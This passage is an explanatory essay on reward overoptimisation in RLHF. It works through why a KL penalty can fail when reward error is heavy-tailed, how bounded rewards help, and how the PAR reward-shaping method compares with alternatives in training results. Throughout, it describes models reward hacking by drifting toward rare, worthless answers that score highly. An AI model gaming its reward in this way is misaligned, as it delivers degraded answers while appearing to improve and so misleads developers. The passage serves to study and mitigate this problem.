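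In a more natural test, the researchers translated the summaries into French, Spanish or German. Accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7%, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 14.5 to 20.0 points. Translating only the texts to be summarised lowered accuracy only to 70.3%, with a gap of 10.8 points. An optimiser that starts from ordinary answers reaches slightly unfamiliar ones first. A reward that reverts to its default only much further out gives no protection there, so the length scale would have to be short enough to cover these answers.

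### When a KL penalty fails

Most chatbot training relies on a safeguard that needs no estimate of uncertainty. It subtracts from the reward β times the KL divergence between the chatbot and a reference model, usually the chatbot as it was before this training. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that the safeguard can fail completely. They write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true quality of an answer and X is the error, and ask how often the reference model produces answers with extreme rewards. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

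Suppose that the reference model's rewards exceed t with probability 1/t³ for large t. Now change the chatbot so that one answer in 100,000 scores above a million, and leave the rest as they were. The average reward rises by at least about 10. The KL divergence is roughly the new probability times the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities, or

10⁻⁵ × log(10⁻⁵ / 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 0.0003.

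With even rarer and more extreme answers, the same gain requires still less divergence from the reference model, and the required divergence tends to zero. The two models are then almost identical, so if true quality is light-tailed, its average stays close to the reference model's. If the probability of a reward above t instead falls like e^(−t), the same gain requires a divergence of about 10, and choosing more extreme answers doesn't reduce it.

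Kwa and colleagues also prove that average quality rises without limit as β shrinks towards zero if the error and true quality are independent and light-tailed, and true quality has no upper limit. They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. Scores from one model, Starling 7B, were approximately normally distributed for answers written by a Llama chatbot. A gradient-based search found a text that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the chatbot was extremely unlikely to write it. Producing that text 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

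If the reward models that Gao, Schulman and Hilton used resembled these, the overoptimisation they observed happened despite light tails. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because error and quality are not independent. In their counterexample, quality (V) has a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of quality, yet average quality returns to zero as one selects for higher and higher rewards, because a very high reward is more likely to come from a large error than from very high quality.

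### Whether a bounded reward is enough

Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. RBF sums, SNGP layers and ordinary outputs that follow a normalisation layer are all bounded. Kwa and colleagues do not prove the rest of this paragraph, which is inferred from their theorems. If all rewards lie in a range of width R, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the average reward to R√(KL/2). With R = 1, a KL divergence of 0.0003 can then raise the average reward by at most 0.012, instead of 10. The range has to be narrow for this to help, because a ceiling far above typical scores still allows rare answers with enormous rewards.

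A bounded reward U meets the light-tail condition as long as true quality V is light-tailed, because the error X = U − V then has light tails too. But it can't meet all the conditions of the reassuring theorem. If U can't exceed 1 while V has no upper limit, X can be at most 1 − V, so X and V can't be independent. A bound therefore prevents the catastrophe at almost zero KL divergence, but doesn't guarantee that more optimisation gives better answers.

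Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 answers from the reference model are good and score 0.9, while one is worthless and scores 1. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability by e^(U/β) and rescales, where U is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty. Worthless answers make up 0.7% of its output when β = 0.05 and 96% when β = 0.01. The maximum score is 1 in both cases, and the failure occurs because the worthless answers are the ones that reach it.

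In practice, a bound can help a great deal. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose Preference as Reward (PAR), which replaces the reward r with

1 / (1 + e^(−(r − r_ref))),

where r_ref is the reward of a reference answer to the same prompt. The result lies between 0 and 1 and is the probability, according to the reward model, that people would prefer the new answer. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with several versions of the reward and had another AI model judge the results. The table gives the win rate against the starting model, adjusted for length, and a score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

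| Reward used in training | Win rate | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw reward | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around a running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid, bounded only above | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Clipping probably failed because its limits follow the running mean of the rewards. As the chatbot's rewards rise, the mean and the upper limit rise too, whereas PAR's upper limit stays at 1.

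Fu and colleagues' account of PAR's success emphasises the critic, a second network that learns to predict the chatbot's future reward during training and becomes unstable when rewards are very large. The tails of the reward may therefore not be the main reason PAR works. PAR made less difference with a training algorithm that has no critic, and on Qwen3-4B-Base the raw reward did not cause a collapse. PAR also did little to improve the best chatbot from each run. Its main benefit was keeping quality high for longer, which gave developers more time to stop training. Two of the researchers checked 200 of the AI judgements by hand. They preferred the trained chatbot's answers in 70.0% and 71.5% of cases, close to the AI judge's 68.5%.

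PAR leaves the reward model's peak in place, because the sigmoid is an increasing function and doesn't change which answer to a given prompt has the highest reward. But PAR shrinks the incentive to reach that peak. Raising r − r_ref from 5 to 10 adds 5 to the raw reward but only 0.0066 to PAR's. With the KL coefficient of 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used, the raw gain would offset the penalty for a KL divergence of 1,000, while the gain under PAR would offset the penalty for only 1.3.
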